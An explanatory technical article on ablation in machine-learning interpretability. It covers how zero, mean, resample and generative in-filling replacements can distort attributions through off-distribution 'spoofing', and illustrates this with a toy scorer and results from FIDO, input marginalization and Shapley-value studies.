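# Keeping ablated states in-distribution by generative in-filling, optimal ablation and retraining

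## Why can removing one part of a state give a misleading answer?

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a machine-learning model's input or internal state contributes to the model's output. A researcher removes the part, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. The part may be a piece of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, or a component, which is any internal part of the model. Components include a neuron, a whole layer's output, an attention head (a unit in a language model that carries information from one word position to another), and a direction in the space of activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

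Much work on explaining models uses this procedure. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, simulate removing input features and differ partly in how they do it. Many of these methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part contributed to an output. Researchers who study the inside of a model also use ablation to look for circuits, small sets of components that supposedly account for the model's behaviour on some task. They test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it.

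A model can't run with part of its state missing. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, and a layer that reads 768 numbers from the layer below needs all 768. Removing a part therefore means putting another value in its place, called the replacement value. The resulting change in the output reflects both the loss of the old value and the effect of the new one, but only the loss is of interest.

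*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly labels a brain scan as showing a tumour. Blacking out regions irrelevant to the diagnosis changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Taken at face value, this result would mean that the classifier had relied on those regions to detect the tumour. Masking generally pushes the classifier's predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks avoid the central patches most likely to contain a tumour.

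### What goes into the gap

Write M(x; A = a) for the output of model M on input x when a researcher sets component A to the value a, and A(x) for the value that A would normally take on x. The basic kinds of replacement, as Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define them, are these:

| Replacement | Ablated output | What fills the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | M(x; A = 0) | zero, or a vector of zeros |
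| Mean | M(x; A = E[A(X′)]) | the component's average over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | M(x; A = A(X′)) | the component's value on another input X′, drawn at random without regard to x |
| Counterfactual | M(x; A = A(π(x))) | the component's value on a matched input π(x), which keeps most of x but lacks the information the task depends on |

Zero is the easiest replacement value to implement but the hardest to defend. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a neuron's activation is normally near 3, zero is an unusual value for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges that zero is arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, and repeats them with means as a check. Networks trained with some form of layer dropout, which switches layers off at random, are an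 exception because zeros occurred during their training. For other networks, according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zero typically produces an off-distribution state, meaning one that is very improbable under the model's training data. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models (networks that learn to score a language model's answers by human preference), classes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction and suggests it only where no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

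Findings can also depend on the choice of replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that eight components of a small language model are enough to produce its next word when every other feed-forward unit and attention channel at that position is set to zero. The same eight may not be enough when the others are set to their averages instead.

Replacing a component's activation with a mean or a resampled value keeps the model closer to its usual activations. However, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes, both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference set. If every reference input is an English sentence about a landmark, the average activation still carries the information that the text is in English and about a landmark. Mean ablation inserts a single average value, which the component may never produce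 on any input. Resampling instead runs the model with many values that the component did produce on some input, and averages the effects.

Counterfactual ablation gives the researcher the most control. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose a researcher overwrites a component with the value it takes on "The Louvre is in". The landmark changes while the language and sentence form stay the same, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the component processes the landmark. However, the researcher has to devise matched inputs for each new task, and Li and Janson warn that for some tasks no suitable ones may exist. They also class the method as only a partial ablation, because the matched input depends on the original input and the replacement value can therefore leak information about it. Zero, mean and resample ablation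 are total ablations because their replacement values are statistically independent of the input.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. In deletion, replacing the value A(x) removes information specific to x that later steps of the computation need.

Spoofing is the insertion of wrong information, and it takes two forms. In the first, the replacement value makes the model treat the input x like a different input x′, so the output is close to what x′ would have produced. In the second, the replacement value contradicts the information about x in the untouched components. The model then processes a combination of values that no training input produced. Later activations can become incoherent because training did not shape how the model handles such combinations.

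To measure what a component contributes, a researcher needs the effect of deletion alone, but the effect of spoofing can be far larger, as an example in Li and Janson's appendix shows. A classifier has only two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for x′. If it merely lost the information in A, it should output (0.5, 0.5). The loss under KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, would then be log 2, or about 0.69 (the paper prints log 0.5, a sign error). But replacing A(x) with A(x′) while the classifier runs on x makes it assign probability 1 to the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

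The state in that last case is one the classifier enters whenever it processes x′. So an ablation can mislead even when the resulting state is in-distribution, and a check for improbable states would not detect the problem.

Conversely, many interventions that create improbable states do no harm. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention on one neuron creates a combination with close to zero probability. But if the later layers respond to the replacement just as they would have responded to the original value, there is no spoofing. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that common interventions often push activations off their natural distribution, and likewise separates harmless departures from pernicious ones.

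### A toy scorer

Suppose a model has learned to score plans, each consisting of two yes/no concepts: whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open.

| Plan (key, door open) | Share of training plans | Score f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 45% | 10 |
| (0, 0) | 45% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | 2 |
| (0, 1) | never | −50 |

The −50 is an arbitrary result of the fitting process, because no training plan has an open door without a key and so the data did not constrain that score. For fractional values of the key, the scorer interpolates linearly, which gives f(k, 1) = −50 + 60k with the door open and f(k, 0) = 2k with the door shut.

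The plan (1, 1) scores 10. Ablating the key by setting it to zero gives the scorer (0, 1), which scores −50, a drop of 60. Replacing the key with its mean over the training plans, 0.55, gives f(0.55, 1) = −17, a drop of 27. Resampling replaces the key with the key from a random training plan. The score stays at 10 in 55% of draws and falls to −50 in the other 45%. The average is again −17 because the scorer is linear in the key.

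By these figures, the key is worth 27 or 60 points, even though the best plan earns 10. The only two training plans that differ in the key alone, (1, 0) and (0, 0), are 2 points apart.

The same pattern holds when we square the difference between each plan's ablated and intact scores and average over all plans, weighted by their training proportions. Li and Janson call this kind of quantity the ablation loss gap, the average difference between ablated and intact outputs under a chosen loss.

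| Replacement for the key | Average squared error | Share contributed by plans (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1620.4 | 1620.0 |
| Resample | 730.2 | 729.0 |
| Mean | 328.7 | 328.1 |

Nearly all of the error comes from (0, 1), the one state that training never covered. Zero ablation sends every (1, 1) plan there, which gives a squared error of 60² on 45% of plans. Resampling sends only 45% of the (1, 1) plans there, so the error is 0.45 × 0.45 × 3600 = 729. Mean ablation moves the (1, 1) plans to (0.55, 1), where interpolation gives the −50 score at (0, 1) a 45% weight. The resulting squared error of 27² on 45% of plans contributes 328.05. Plans with the door shut add about one point or less in each row.

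All three replacements are total ablations, so they delete the same information about the key. By Li and Janson's argument, missing information therefore cannot explain why one does more damage than another. At least 1291.7 of the 1620.4 error under zero ablation must be spoofing. Most of the remaining error is also suspect. Changing only f(0, 1) from −50 to 10 does not affect the score of any plan that occurred in training, but it lowers the average errors to 0.4 for zero ablation, 1.2 for resampling and 0.6 for the mean. Ablating the key from (1, 1) then no longer changes the score.

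The toy also contains a less obvious case of spoofing. Zeroing out the key in the plan (1, 0) gives the scorer (0, 0), an ordinary state that makes up 45% of the training data, and the score falls from 2 to 0. A zero in the key's place means "no key", which is false of this plan and different from having no information about the key.

### The off-distribution problem for a trained model

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe a general problem with explanations that work by altering inputs, which arises whenever the altered inputs used to build or judge an explanation fall outside the model's training distribution. Hooker and colleagues made the best-known complaint in 2019, when they proposed retraining as the solution. They argued that if performance falls after features are removed,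 one cannot tell whether the lost information or the shift in distribution caused the drop.

Hase and colleagues think this complaint is too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop by changing the model's prediction. In their view, asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

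Hase and colleagues argue that explanations based on off-distribution inputs are "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, because they communicate something other than what their audience assumes. A reader who hears that a word was "important" assumes this reflects how the model learned from data to treat that word as evidence. But the model had no data to learn from for an off-distribution input, so its output depends heavily on the designer's modelling choices and on the random seed that set the network's initial weights. They illustrate this with BERT, a language model, trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the researcher replaces the word with the placeholder BERT uses for a hidden word. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the placeholder alone, an input that never appeared in the sentiment data.

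The score of (0, 1) in the toy example is the same sort of quantity. Training did not constrain it, but it determines whether the key appears to be worth 60 points or none. The objection to Hooker and colleagues is fair against anyone who wants to know how the same model would have handled the altered input had it been familiar. It has less force against the division into deletion and spoofing, because Li and Janson compare replacement values inside one fixed model, which requires no hypothetical retraining.

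How much this matters in real networks varies a lot. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words from test sentences and changed only the method of removal, so any difference in accuracy came from what filled the gaps. On a sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with the placeholder.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran a stricter test on image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its mean and recorded the disturbance this caused. Then they applied the same disturbance at the same place with its channels shuffled, which kept its size but removed its relation to what the block had computed. If the real ablation hurts no more than the shuffled one, the damage is little evidence of what the block contains. In MambaVision-T, which mixes two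 kinds of processing block, the two were almost indistinguishable, with an average difference in accuracy across blocks of between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points (a 90% interval) over 50,000 images. Real ablations lowered accuracy more than shuffled ones by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, and by up to 1.0 in Swin-T, another transformer.

So mean ablation picks up content in some networks. The MambaVision result needs careful interpretation because removing a single block causes an average drop of only 0.11 to 0.34 points across the three model sizes, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 in the other two networks, so any effect of content would also be small. As a share of the total damage, content accounts for about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T when measured by accuracy, and far less than in DeiT-Small.

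Zero ablation and mean ablation can give similar results simply because a model's mean activations are close to zero, so their agreement doesn't show that either is harmless. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers ablated the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task, first with zeros and then with means. The resulting drops in performance correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with correlations of 0.988 or higher have mean activations of around 0.0001 or less, so the two interventions were nearly identical. In GPT-2, where the means often differ clearly from zero, the choice of replacement value made a difference. In the same experiment, mean ablation of random units lowered performance by 5.82% on average, not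 far below the 7.88% for the selected units.

Researchers have proposed three remedies. Generative in-filling replaces the removed part with a value drawn from a generative model conditioned on the rest of the state, so the completed state resembles one the data could have produced. Optimal ablation replaces the part with the constant that minimizes the ablation loss gap. Retraining fits the model again on data with that part missing, so the altered inputs are no longer new to it.

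## How does generative in-filling replace what was removed?

Generative in-filling, like resample ablation, draws the replacement value at random, but only from values that fit what the researcher has kept. If the researcher removes a square from the middle of a lawn in an image, the replacement will usually be more grass, occasionally a daisy or a dog, and almost never night sky.

Write R for the removed part of an input, K for the part the researcher keeps, and p(c | K, R) for the probability that a classifier assigns to class c. In-filling aims at the classifier's output averaged over everything the missing part could have been, given the rest:

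p(c | K) = E[ p(c | K, R̂) ], with R̂ drawn from p(R | K)

Nobody knows the distribution p(R | K) for photographs or sentences, so researchers approximate it with a generative model trained to complete them. They sample several completions, run the classifier on each and average the outputs. The attribution for R is the difference between the intact output and this average, often expressed in log-odds as log₂ odds(c | K, R) − log₂ odds(c | K), where the odds are p/(1 − p). If removing R lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and R scores log₂ 9, or about 3.2. A negative score means R counted against the class.

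In the toy scorer of plans, the conditional distributions come directly from the training proportions. Removing the key from the plan (1, 1) leaves an open door. Every training plan with an open door also has the key, so the only possible in-fill is the key itself and the score stays at 10. Removing the door instead leaves the key. Of every 55 training plans with a key, 45 have the door open and 10 have it shut, so the average score is (45 × 10 + 10 × 2)/55 = 8.55, a drop of 1.45.

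| Plan (key, door open) | Intact score | Key in-filled | Door in-filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 8.55 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.36 | 8.55 |

The arbitrary score of −50 does not affect any of these numbers, because in-filling never builds the plan (0, 1). The average squared error from removing the key, counted draw by draw, is 0.65, compared with 730.2 for resampling. The last row also shows that the shut door lowers the score of the plan (1, 0) by about 6.5 points relative to what one would expect from a plan with a key, an effect that the earlier replacements obscured.

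In-filling is not a total ablation in Li and Janson's sense, because the replacement value depends on the rest of the input. In (1, 1), the key can be inferred with certainty from the door, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting drop of zero means that the key is unimportant.

### Patches conditioned on their surroundings

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) builds on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The older method also averaged over the missing feature, but it drew values from the feature's overall distribution p(R), regardless of the rest of the input. This amounts to resample ablation, and it is a poor approximation for images because a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours.

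Modelling a pixel given all the rest of the image was infeasible, so Zintgraf and colleagues conditioned only on a small neighbourhood and used the same model at every position. They slide a 10 × 10 patch across the image inside a larger 14 × 14 patch. A multivariate normal distribution over the larger patch models the inner pixels given the two-pixel border around them. For each position, they draw 10 fillings (more made no significant difference) and compute the change in log-odds. A pixel's final score is the average change over all the patches that covered it. Covert and colleagues describe this as an approximation to sampling from the full conditional distribution.

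Under this scheme, a pixel gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In Zintgraf and colleagues' examples, an ostrich and a saxophone, the maps concentrate more on the object than maps made by drawing from p(R). In the saxophone image, drawing from p(R) gave importance to parts that the surrounding pixels easily predict. Zintgraf and colleagues compared these maps by eye, without a quantitative measure.

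The normal distribution is also a crude generator. It can continue a colour gradient, but it can't reconstruct the missing part of a face from a two-pixel border. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which conditional removal avoids off-distribution inputs but requires a conditional density model.

### FIDO

A sliding window tests one square at a time, so it can miss evidence that a classifier combines from separate parts of an image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduces FIDO (filling in the dropout region), which instead searches for a whole region, possibly in several pieces. FIDO works on any differentiable classifier.

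Each pixel has its own probability θ of staying in the image, initially 0.5. FIDO flips a weighted coin for every pixel, a Bernoulli draw, to produce a mask z with 1 for each pixel it keeps and 0 for each it removes. A generator receives the kept pixels and paints a complete image x̂ that fits them. The classifier then sees a mixture of the two:

φ(x, z) = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x̂

where ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel. The kept pixels are therefore always the originals. FIDO computes the log-odds s of the class for this mixture, adjusts θ, and repeats with new masks and new in-fills.

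How θ should move depends on the objective, and Chang and colleagues took two from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal:

- **Smallest deletion region:** minimise the average of s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of pixels removed). This finds a small region whose replacement destroys the classification.
- **Smallest supporting region:** minimise the average of −s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of pixels kept). This finds a small region that preserves the classification when everything else is new.

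The constant λ sets the price of a larger region. (The paper prints the two penalties the other way round. Under its own definition of the mask, that would reward removing the whole image in the first case and keeping all of it in the second.)

One technical obstacle remains. Trying every mask is impossible, since an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50176 of them, and gradient descent can't work through a coin flip, whose result jumps between 0 and 1. FIDO therefore uses the Concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in for the coin. With v drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, σ the logistic function and t a "temperature", the mask value is

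z = σ( [log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(v/(1 − v))] / t )

This changes smoothly with θ, so it has a gradient. At the temperature of 0.1 that Chang and colleagues used, it also stays close to the 0 or 1 of a real coin flip. For example, θ = 0.5 and v = 0.6 give about 0.98. The approximation slightly biases the gradients. After 300 batches of masks, the values of θ form the map of which pixels matter.

Chang and colleagues compared six ways of producing x̂. Three are the usual heuristics: the mean colour, a blurred copy and random colours. The other three use the unmasked pixels. They are a local average and two neural generators, including CA-GAN, a generative adversarial network that Yu and colleagues had trained to complete images. In a preliminary check on 1,000 images, they removed pixels at random, which should rarely destroy the evidence for the class. A ResNet classifier consistently gave the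 correct class a higher probability after in-filling by either generator than after any of the heuristics. This is fairly direct evidence that much of the damage from grey or blurred pixels comes from the replacement pixels rather than from the loss of the original ones.

### Why deletion produced more artifacts

Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts (stray highlighted pixels with no apparent relation to the object) under the deletion objective, especially with mean-colour filling. They suspect that this objective is too easy to satisfy. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, and raising the probability of any of the other 999 lowers that of the right one. A small pattern that means nothing to a person can do this, as in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The supporting objective requires the classifier to stay confident in one particular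 class, and few accidental patterns achieve that. Chang and colleagues add that background texture may also be easier to generate. They used the supporting objective in their remaining experiments.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, using the same generator, which they call DeepFill-v1. To preserve a class with few pixels, FIDO keeps part of the object, and the generator fills in nearly everything else. The generator had learned to fill holes in a scene rather than build one around a bird. On 50 bird photographs, filling in the background produced unnatural images with feathers or beaks pasted into the scenery, while filling in the bird gave a realistic empty background.

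These findings are compatible because the off-distribution problem comes back in both cases, but through different models. Deletion makes it easier to exploit weaknesses in the classifier, and preservation pushes the generator outside its training distribution.

### How well FIDO did

In their first quantitative test, Chang and colleagues measured how much of each highlighted region lay outside a human-drawn box around the object in 1,971 ImageNet images. FIDO with CA-GAN had the smallest share outside. They treat that share as a proxy for artifacts, but a classifier may use what surrounds an object. In one of their own examples, FIDO highlights the net around a fish, and they present this as a discovery about the classifier, although the box test would count those pixels as errors.

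When the maps were used to predict the bounding boxes, FIDO with CA-GAN was wrong on 57.0% of 50,000 images, compared with 53.1% for mean-colour filling and 46.9% for a fixed box in the centre of every image. A small region inside the object does well on the first test but badly on this one because it covers too little of the box. Together, the two results show that the maps are compact but don't establish whether they are correct.

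The pixel-removal test comes closer to measuring the classifier's own behaviour. On 1,533 correctly classified images, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. A better saliency map should need fewer. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest, but CA-GAN also supplied the replacement pixels during the test, which Chang and colleagues concede may have helped. They reply that FIDO also beat the heuristics when it used the local average or a different neural generator, a variational autoencoder, even though CA-GAN supplied the replacement pixels in those tests too. This supports in-filling over blurring in general, but it is weaker evidence that CA-GAN is the best filler.

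Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, go further and argue that FIDO's maps reflect the pre-trained generator more than the classifier, because the result depends heavily on how well the generator can rebuild an image from fragments. If it can recreate a whole bird from an eye, the eye alone is enough to support the class "bird", whatever else the classifier normally uses. They don't report an experiment on FIDO that separates the generator's influence from the classifier's.

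### Putting an inpainter into existing methods

FIDO changed the search procedure and the filling at the same time. Agarwal and Nguyen tried to isolate the filling by inserting an inpainter, a generator that completes images, into three existing methods:

- Sliding-Patch, which moves a grey square over the image.
- LIME, which greys out random groups of segments and fits a simple model to the results.
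- Meaningful Perturbation, which optimises a mask that blurs the image.

They ran these on 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, with a ResNet-50 classifier for each.

In one example, a classifier labelled a picture a freight car with probability 0.832. Greying out the background while leaving the car visible cut that to 0.003, a bigger fall than when a grey square covered part of the car. The effect is systematic. About 20.5% of LIME's greyed images got one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). Grey segments remove the object, but they also look like a puzzle. With in-filling, the labels spread almost evenly over the classes.

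The inpainter also removed objects more thoroughly than two standard alternatives, blurring and greying out. After Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs, another classifier still recognised the species in 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the greyed ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones. Random noise lowered this to 4.4% but looks nothing like a natural image, so low recognition alone can't show that a filling is good.

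Adding the inpainter to the attribution methods gave these ImageNet results, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Localisation error, original | Localisation error, in-filled | Deletion score, original | Deletion score, in-filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding-Patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 (simplified Meaningful Perturbation) | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

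Localisation error is the share of images on which a box derived from the map misses the human-drawn box. The deletion score measures how fast the class probability falls as pixels are turned grey in order of importance. In-filling improved all three methods on both measures, and it also improved their deletion scores on Places365. The localisation gains are small, however. Sliding-Patch with in-filling does about as well as drawing a box around the entire image, for which the paper gives two error figures, 38.56% and 39.7%. The deletion score is also computed on greyed-out images, the kind that the inpainter was meant to avoid.

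LIME did equally well with and without the inpainter on a third measure, which crops the image to its most important patch and checks whether the classifier still recognises it. Agarwal and Nguyen also report, without showing the data, that adding the inpainter to the original Meaningful Perturbation did not make its maps more accurate. They first had to remove four of that method's settings, which produced MP2. Most of the improvement came from this step, which cut the localisation error from 29.35% to 24.4%, while in-filling cut it by another 0.37 percentage points.

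MP2 with ordinary blurring already beat FIDO on both localisation (24.4% against 27.9%) and deletion (0.1530 against 0.1638), which weakens their case against FIDO's supporting objective. They cite the better scores of MP2 with in-filling as confirmation that deletion is the right objective to combine with an inpainter, but something other than that pairing may explain the lead.

The clearest gain from in-filling may be stability. LIME's map of an image can change between runs with different random seeds. In-filling made the maps more alike across runs on average, though plain LIME was more stable on images of birds and medium-sized objects. The Sliding-Patch results show why in-filling helps. A large grey square placed entirely outside the object's bounding box still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square.

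### Replacement words

For text, a language model can propose replacements and estimate how likely each one is. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide one token (roughly a word) and use BERT to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. They run the classifier on the sentence with each candidate filled in and average the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. This computes the target quantity by direct summation instead of sampling.

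In one example, a classifier rates the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the zero token, normally used for padding, lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma seem to carry some of the sentiment. BERT's candidate replacements include "a", which gives a probability of 0.977, and "not", which gives 0.457. But BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it barely affects the likelihood-weighted average.

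Averaging over alternatives can also detect that a word softens a sentence. In a review that calls a film a bit disappointing, the likely substitutes for "bit" include stronger words that make the review more negative. "Bit" therefore correctly gets a negative score for the class "negative", whereas zero erasure missed its softening effect.

Across 500 interpretations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 with in-filling and 0.175 with zero erasure. On 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words with a matching sentiment tag with in-filling, compared with 64% with zero erasure. These checks don't depend on BERT because they use human labels. Kim and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which in-filling scored 0.4972 and zero erasure 0.5284 (lower is better). BERT also supplied the replacement words in that test,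 which favors in-filling in the same way that using CA-GAN favored FIDO. They stopped the test once 20% of the words had been replaced, because BERT was trained to fill only a few gaps at a time.

### In-filling towards a chosen class

More recent image generators follow written instructions, which makes a different kind of replacement possible. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to grade attribution methods. Such a grade is needed because pixel-removal benchmarks give contradictory rankings, according to *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, which also notes that replacements now range from the mean to diffusion-based inpainting.

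Cohen and colleagues first find the classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, by generating 20 images from each class name and keeping the class if the classifier recognises at least half of them. This leaves 661 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for a vision transformer. For each test image, they look up the classifier's second most likely class, which must be one of those kept. They then mask the patches that the attribution method ranks highest, starting with 10% of the image, and have Stable Diffusion fill the masked area using the name of that second class as the prompt. The result counts as a success for the attribution method only if the classifier switches to exactly that class, so a switch to any other class, such as jigsaw puzzle or maze, doesn't count.

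After the classifier switches to the second class, Cohen and colleagues compute a new map of the evidence for that class. The score is the share of the new map's top pixels that fall either in the repainted area or where the original image already had evidence for the second class. They repaint at most 50% of the image because, with larger holes, Stable Diffusion often reaches the second class by simply adding another object. That changes the classifier's answer whether or not the first map had highlighted the right pixels.

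A useful metric should rate maps of random pixels well below real attribution methods. On a 0 to 1 scale, the average gap with generative in-filling was 0.49 for ResNet-50, 0.55 for VGG and 0.69 for an AlexNet that separates cats from dogs. The best conventional filling reached 0.43, 0.42 and 0.32 on the same models. For the vision transformer, blurring was slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.57. In a study, 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that the new metric favoured. This shows that the maps look sensible to people, but it is weaker evidence that they describe what the classifier used.

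Cohen and colleagues draw fillings from p(R | K, second class), which inserts evidence for a particular alternative. Estimating the average output over plausible values would instead mean drawing from p(R | K), and the output would barely move if most plausible fillings still showed the original class. Under Li and Janson's division, the procedure is deliberate spoofing, though with a realistic image. A switch in the classifier's decision shows that the region can determine the decision, but doesn't measure how much the classifier loses when the region is unknown.

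In the toy scorer, averaging over the door in (1, 1) lowers the score by 1.45 points, whereas specifying a shut door gives (1, 0) and lowers it by 8. The targeted version has no plausible answer for the key.

Shih and colleagues had already argued for targeted replacement because some questions are comparative. Roundness helps explain why a classifier labels an image "apple", but not why it chooses "apple" over "orange". Their generator produces a realistic image of the second class that stays as close as possible to the original. They also included the classifier under study in the generator's training, so that the replacement reflects what the classifier associates with an orange.

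Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, use in-filling to remove whole objects. They had the image model Nano Banana 2 erase objects one at a time from 307 photographs, making 1,306 altered versions, and measured how much the descriptions by 19 vision-language models changed. They made one in-fill per object and averaged over five descriptions of each image. Here too the replacement is not a draw from p(R | K), which would sometimes put the object back. Fourteen people checked that the objects were gone, and Wen and colleagues discarded masks covering more than 30% of a picture because large holes led the generator to invent content. The models agreed with the human consensus on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, compared with 73% agreement between groups of people. Wen and colleagues report that inpainting artifacts don't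 account for this gap.

### What it costs

In-filling needs a generator trained on the relevant kind of data. Agarwal and Nguyen found only two versions of one public inpainter that covered both of their datasets. A generator trained on everyday photographs is little use for microscope slides, and *IBO* (2024) develops inpainting specifically for histopathology, the study of diseased tissue. The generator's quality also limits the quality of the explanation, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Excluding the classes that the generator renders poorly avoids this problem, but leaves about a third of ImageNet's classes untested.

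In-filling also takes a lot of computing time, because every mask requires new completions and each completion requires a run of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. FIDO took about one minute on a single 2018 graphics processor. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image, but their sliding patch visits 66 × 66 positions, so at that speed the in-fills alone would take nearly a quarter of an hour. For text, trying every token in BERT's vocabulary requires more than 30,000 runs of the classifier per word. Kim and colleagues reduced this number by ignoring candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. Cohen and colleagues save time by using in-filling only to grade finished maps, which they estimate takes 10 iterations per image, compared with the 300 or more needed to build a map by in-filling.

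## What does in-filling hide when features are correlated?

Removing the key from the plan (1, 1) by in-filling leaves the toy scorer's output at 10, so the key appears to contribute nothing. A second scorer is identical to the first except that it gives 8 instead of −50 to the plan (0, 1), which has an open door and no key. Setting the key to zero distinguishes the two scorers, because the output drops by 60 points for the first and 2 for the second. In-filling gives a drop of zero for both, and all their other in-filled scores match too, because in-filling never produces (0, 1), the only plan they score differently.

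Zero correctly measures how much the key adds to a prediction of the score when the door is known to be open, because in the training plans it adds nothing with either scorer. But in-filling can't show how a scorer would treat a plan that combines features in a new way, whether it uses the key when the door is open, or whether someone has swapped one scorer for the other. To learn any of this, a researcher has to run the scorer on (0, 1), however improbable that plan is.

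### Two versions of the Shapley value

Researchers who work on Shapley values disagree about the same choice. A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the model's output on a given input. To compute it, we start with no known features, add them one at a time and record how much the model's average output changes when we add that feature. The value is the average of these changes over every possible order. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output over the data.

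At most steps some features are still missing, so the researcher has to fill them in. Write S for the known features and x_S for their values. The two main options are:

- **Conditional replacement:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The missing features come from their distribution given the known ones, as in generative in-filling.
- **Marginal replacement:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The missing features come from a random training example, regardless of the known ones, as in resample ablation.

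Much of the literature calls these "observational" and "interventional", or "on-manifold" and "off-manifold". The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two coincide only when the features are independent.

In the toy example, the plan (1, 1) scores 10 and the average training plan scores 4.7, so the Shapley values of the key and the door must add up to 5.3.

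| Replacement | Scorer | Key | Door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | either | 1.92 | 3.38 |
| Marginal | f(0, 1) = −50 | 13.95 | −8.65 |
| Marginal | f(0, 1) = 8 | 0.90 | 4.40 |

Under conditional replacement the key now gets some credit, because in one of the two orders it is added before the door and does carry information. The two scorers still get identical values. Marginal replacement gives them different values, but for the first scorer it implies that the open door makes the best plan worse by 8.65 points, when shutting the door would actually make it worse by 8 points.

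### Credit for a feature the model never reads

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional replacement but computed it with marginal replacement, as a convenient approximation. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this was a mistake, because marginal replacement already gave the right quantity.

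Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. In the data, both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. On the input (1, 1), the average output is 0.5 before either feature is fixed. Under conditional replacement, if x₂ is fixed first, every in-fill for x₁ must also be 1, so the average rises by 0.5. If x₂ is fixed second, x₁ is already fixed and the average doesn't change. The Shapley value of x₂ averages these two orders, so it is 0.25, the same as that of x₁. Under marginal replacement, fixing x₂ does not affect the values drawn for x₁, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

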